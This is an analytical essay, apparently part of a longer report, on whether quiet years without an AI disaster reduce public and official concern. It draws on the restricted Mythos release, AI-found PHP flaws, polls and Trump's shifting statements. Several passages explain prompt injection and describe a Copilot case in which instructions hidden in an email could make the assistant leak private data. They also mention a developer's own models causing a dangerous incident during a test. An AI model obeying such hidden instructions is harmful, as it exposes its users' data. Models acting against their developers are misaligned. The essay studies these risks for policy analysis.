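In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier models that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

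Six months after the Mythos announcement, on 21 October, the makers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws while checking its code with models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

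People can read both events in either of the ways that Tinsley and colleagues compared in their experiments.

| Event | As a disaster avoided | As a disaster that almost happened | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos | The developer recognized the danger and gave defenders a head start | One company's voluntary decision kept the model away from attackers | How much software defenders repaired before other developers caught up |
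| PHP flaws | Researchers used AI to find the flaws, and the fixes arrived before any mass attack | Attackers with similar models could have found the flaws first | How many sites had installed the fixes when working attacks appeared |

The Mythos release may not have been a near-miss. If Anthropic's procedures reliably hold back dangerous models, a safeguard worked as planned. If luck played a part, it was that Anthropic built such a model before a developer with less caution or less money, which might have sold it to anyone.

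In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about Mythos. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite that uncertainty. But if other developers kept to the trend, Anthropic's decision to withhold the model could give defenders only about seven months. An official who felt reassured by that decision in April should therefore have planned for someone else to have a similar model.

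The quiet months after the general release in June are poor evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious, because defenders may have made repairs and the new safeguards may have stopped attacks. Similarly, the quiet New Year after the Y2K repairs was weak evidence that the concern had been excessive, because the repairs may have prevented failures.

Officials can infer from the lack of a mass attack on PHP sites that the barrier of fixes and temporary restrictions was at least good enough for the first five days. They can infer much less about how often such a crisis will come. If AI can now find serious flaws in widely used software that people had overlooked, crises like this could become more frequent, and an official who was unsure about both the barrier and the frequency of crises should probably be more worried than before. In the long run crises may become less frequent, since each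 program has a limited number of serious flaws and every repair removes one.

The successful attacks on decoy servers prove that the flaws were usable and that attackers were trying to exploit them, so a lack of interest does not explain the calm. To learn how narrow the escape was, investigators would need to compare the dates when sites installed the fixes with the dates when attackers first tried to break in.

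### Security flaws that have not led to a disaster

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* whether anyone would care about prompt injection, a known weakness in AI agents, if it never caused a headline-grabbing loss (Willison, 2025). In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text obeys them. Willison was recommending an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's theory to the problem.

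Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know that the models don't always follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. They let agents that read untrusted text take actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so companies, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", and they gradually become less careful or stop having people check the agents' work.

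An incident made public in June 2025 shows how this could happen. The security firm Aim revealed that an attacker could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The employee did not have to click on anything, because Copilot could read instructions hidden in the email while answering an unrelated question. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been harmed. A manager could conclude that the industry finds its flaws in time, or that anyone able to email an employee could have exploited an assistant with access to private files.

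Rehberger supports his argument with examples but does not measure whether companies have relaxed their standards. His account also stretches Vaughan's theory somewhat, because NASA had written standards and formally accepted each departure from them, whereas many companies that use AI agents never had a standard to depart from. The absence of a major attack is also some evidence of safety, since criminals would presumably use prompt injection more if it were easy and profitable.

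Years without an attack are a worse guide to future risk than years without a flood, because attackers learn new methods. Once a criminal finds a profitable way to hijack AI agents, others can copy it within days, so a long period without attacks could end with many at once.

The events of 2026 do not settle the matter. A headline-grabbing AI security incident did occur within eight months of Willison's post. OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026), and Amodei cited the incident when he called for slower development. In September Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI. But the danger in July came from a developer's own models during a test, whereas Rehberger had warned about outsiders taking over somebody else's agent. Companies could respond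 seriously to the first problem and still neglect the second, as NASA did when it rebuilt its boosters but went on accepting the loss of foam.

Organizations that report their own close calls have reason to emphasize how well they coped, but OpenAI described this one as a warning. It may have been sincere. A company that sells AI also has less to lose from a story about how powerful its products are than an airline has from a story about a close call.

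### Has the public become less concerned?

Polls show more concern about AI among Americans in 2025 than in 2021, although they should show a decline if quiet years lower concern. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

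Concern rose sharply without a disaster and then hardly changed for two years. The small drop after 2023 is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. Pew's question is also broad, and respondents may be thinking about jobs or schoolwork. The polling company YouGov asked more directly whether people were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, and in the summer of 2025, 43% were. This is also a small change over a period in which AI went from a novelty to a common tool.

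Polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread worry about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published in October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question was worded differently from YouGov's, so the 30-point difference between their results doesn't prove that concern had risen by that much, but it would be hard to argue from these results that the public had stopped worrying.

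The 2026 polls also cannot show how uneventful years affect concern, because they followed the Hugging Face attack and months of warnings from the heads of AI companies. The period from 2023 to 2025 is a better test, and the public's concern fell very little during those years. Perhaps uneventful experience has less effect when people keep hearing new warnings. Or it may have lowered concern while the rapid improvement of AI raised it by about the same amount, in which case a poll could not detect either effect.

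Personal experience of AI is also limited evidence about its risks. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and each of them has probably had hundreds of harmless conversations. Those conversations are reasonable evidence that a chatbot will not hurt its user today, but they don't test whether a future system could escape control, just as shuttle flights without foam loss did not test whether the wing could survive a foam strike.

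### Governments between 2023 and 2025

Evidence about officials is thinner. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and co-authors surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from a minority to a majority of Republicans, while Democrats supported it in both years. That fits the jump in Pew's polls, but both surveys were too early to show how several years without a disaster affect concern. Local officials also have little role in preventing an AI catastrophe.

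The language of international meetings on AI changed as the research would lead one to expect. In November 2023 the British government held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called the third meeting in the series, in February 2025, the "AI Action Summit". J.D. Vance, the US vice president, told the audience there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India called the next meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

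Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off. He did not cite the 15 months without a disaster as a reason, although the change looks like concern fading over that period. The United States had also changed governments, and the new president had promised during his campaign to repeal his predecessor's order on AI. A different party with different views would probably have changed the policy even after a bad year.

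Other officials became more willing to act during the same quiet period. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models, but wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". A year later he signed a narrower one. The European Union and New York also passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. A clean record probably doesn't affect all officials in the same way, since some passed their first AI safety laws while others dropped the word "safety" from their summits. The laws may still have been weaker than they would have been after a disaster.

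### President Trump in the autumn of 2026

Donald Trump's statements are the most closely documented case of an official changing position. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight, and he issued a fuller one of his own only in June 2026, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk also asked the industry to slow down.

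Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that made only China happy, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

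His tone softened over the next few weeks. On 27 September he had dinner with Amodei, whose calls for safeguards he had rejected, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The next day he told TIME (2026) that Amodei was "very smart" and a little different from what he had expected. On 29 September he announced that he and the heads of several AI companies had signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing.

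On 4 October Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes his announcement that the force would keep the United States in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Neither the accord nor the task force imposed legal requirements on companies.

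In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, Trump said that the dangers of AI were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it remained unclear how much regulation he would accept. Eleven days later he warned foreign leaders against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

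The reasons Trump gave have little to do with the absence of a disaster. He spoke mostly about China, the American lead and investment in the industry, which accounts for a large share of the economic growth of his second term. In September he also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was claiming that a safeguard works, but it depends partly on him being president and won't outlast his presidency in that form.

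Years without an AI disaster may still have made it easier for the president to say "hoax". He could hardly have used the word if AI had killed thousands of people the year before. But no such disaster had happened by either September or November, so its absence cannot explain why his tone changed between those months.

The Hugging Face attack does not explain the timing well either, because it happened two months before he dismissed the danger. The dinner with Amodei fits better, since the accord and the task force followed within eight days. Politics also fits better, because by September AI had become a liability for Republicans, as voters worried about data centers, jobs and their children's education. The CBS interview came days after an election in which the party lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's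 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Trump could not run again, but his party had good reasons to want a change of tone.

His policy changed less than his tone. Reuters points out that he had previously favoured letting companies police themselves, and the September accord let them do so. Someone can consistently accept light guardrails and oppose robust regulation. His administration also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in November it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. These measures suggest that officials were concerned about some dangers from AI, specifically who controlled the technology, and perhaps worried less about whether it could be controlled at all.

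### What it would take to isolate the effect of quiet years

No study has isolated the effect of years without a disaster on officials' concern about AI. Public statements are weak evidence of that concern because officials can be franker in private. Harold Brown, for example, wrote much more frankly about the false missile warnings in a private memo than in the answers he drafted for the press. The equivalent papers on AI may stay secret for decades.

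It is also hard to learn from AI how years without a disaster affect officials' concern, because much else changed at the same time. Between 2022 and 2026, the models improved enormously, the industry became central to the American economy, rivalry with China grew, and several governments changed hands. Any of these could have a larger effect on concern, in either direction, than four years without a disaster.

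An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give a large group of legislators and their staff the same forecast of AI risk, with an added paragraph for half of them about the years without a catastrophe. They could then ask how likely a catastrophe seems, how dangerous AI feels, and how much the government should spend on prevention. The rover experiments showed why the survey should ask about spending as well as probability. Other groups could read about the Hugging Face attack, described either as an incident that companies contained or as one that better models would have made far worse. Repeating the survey with the same officials each year would show whether their concern fades between incidents.
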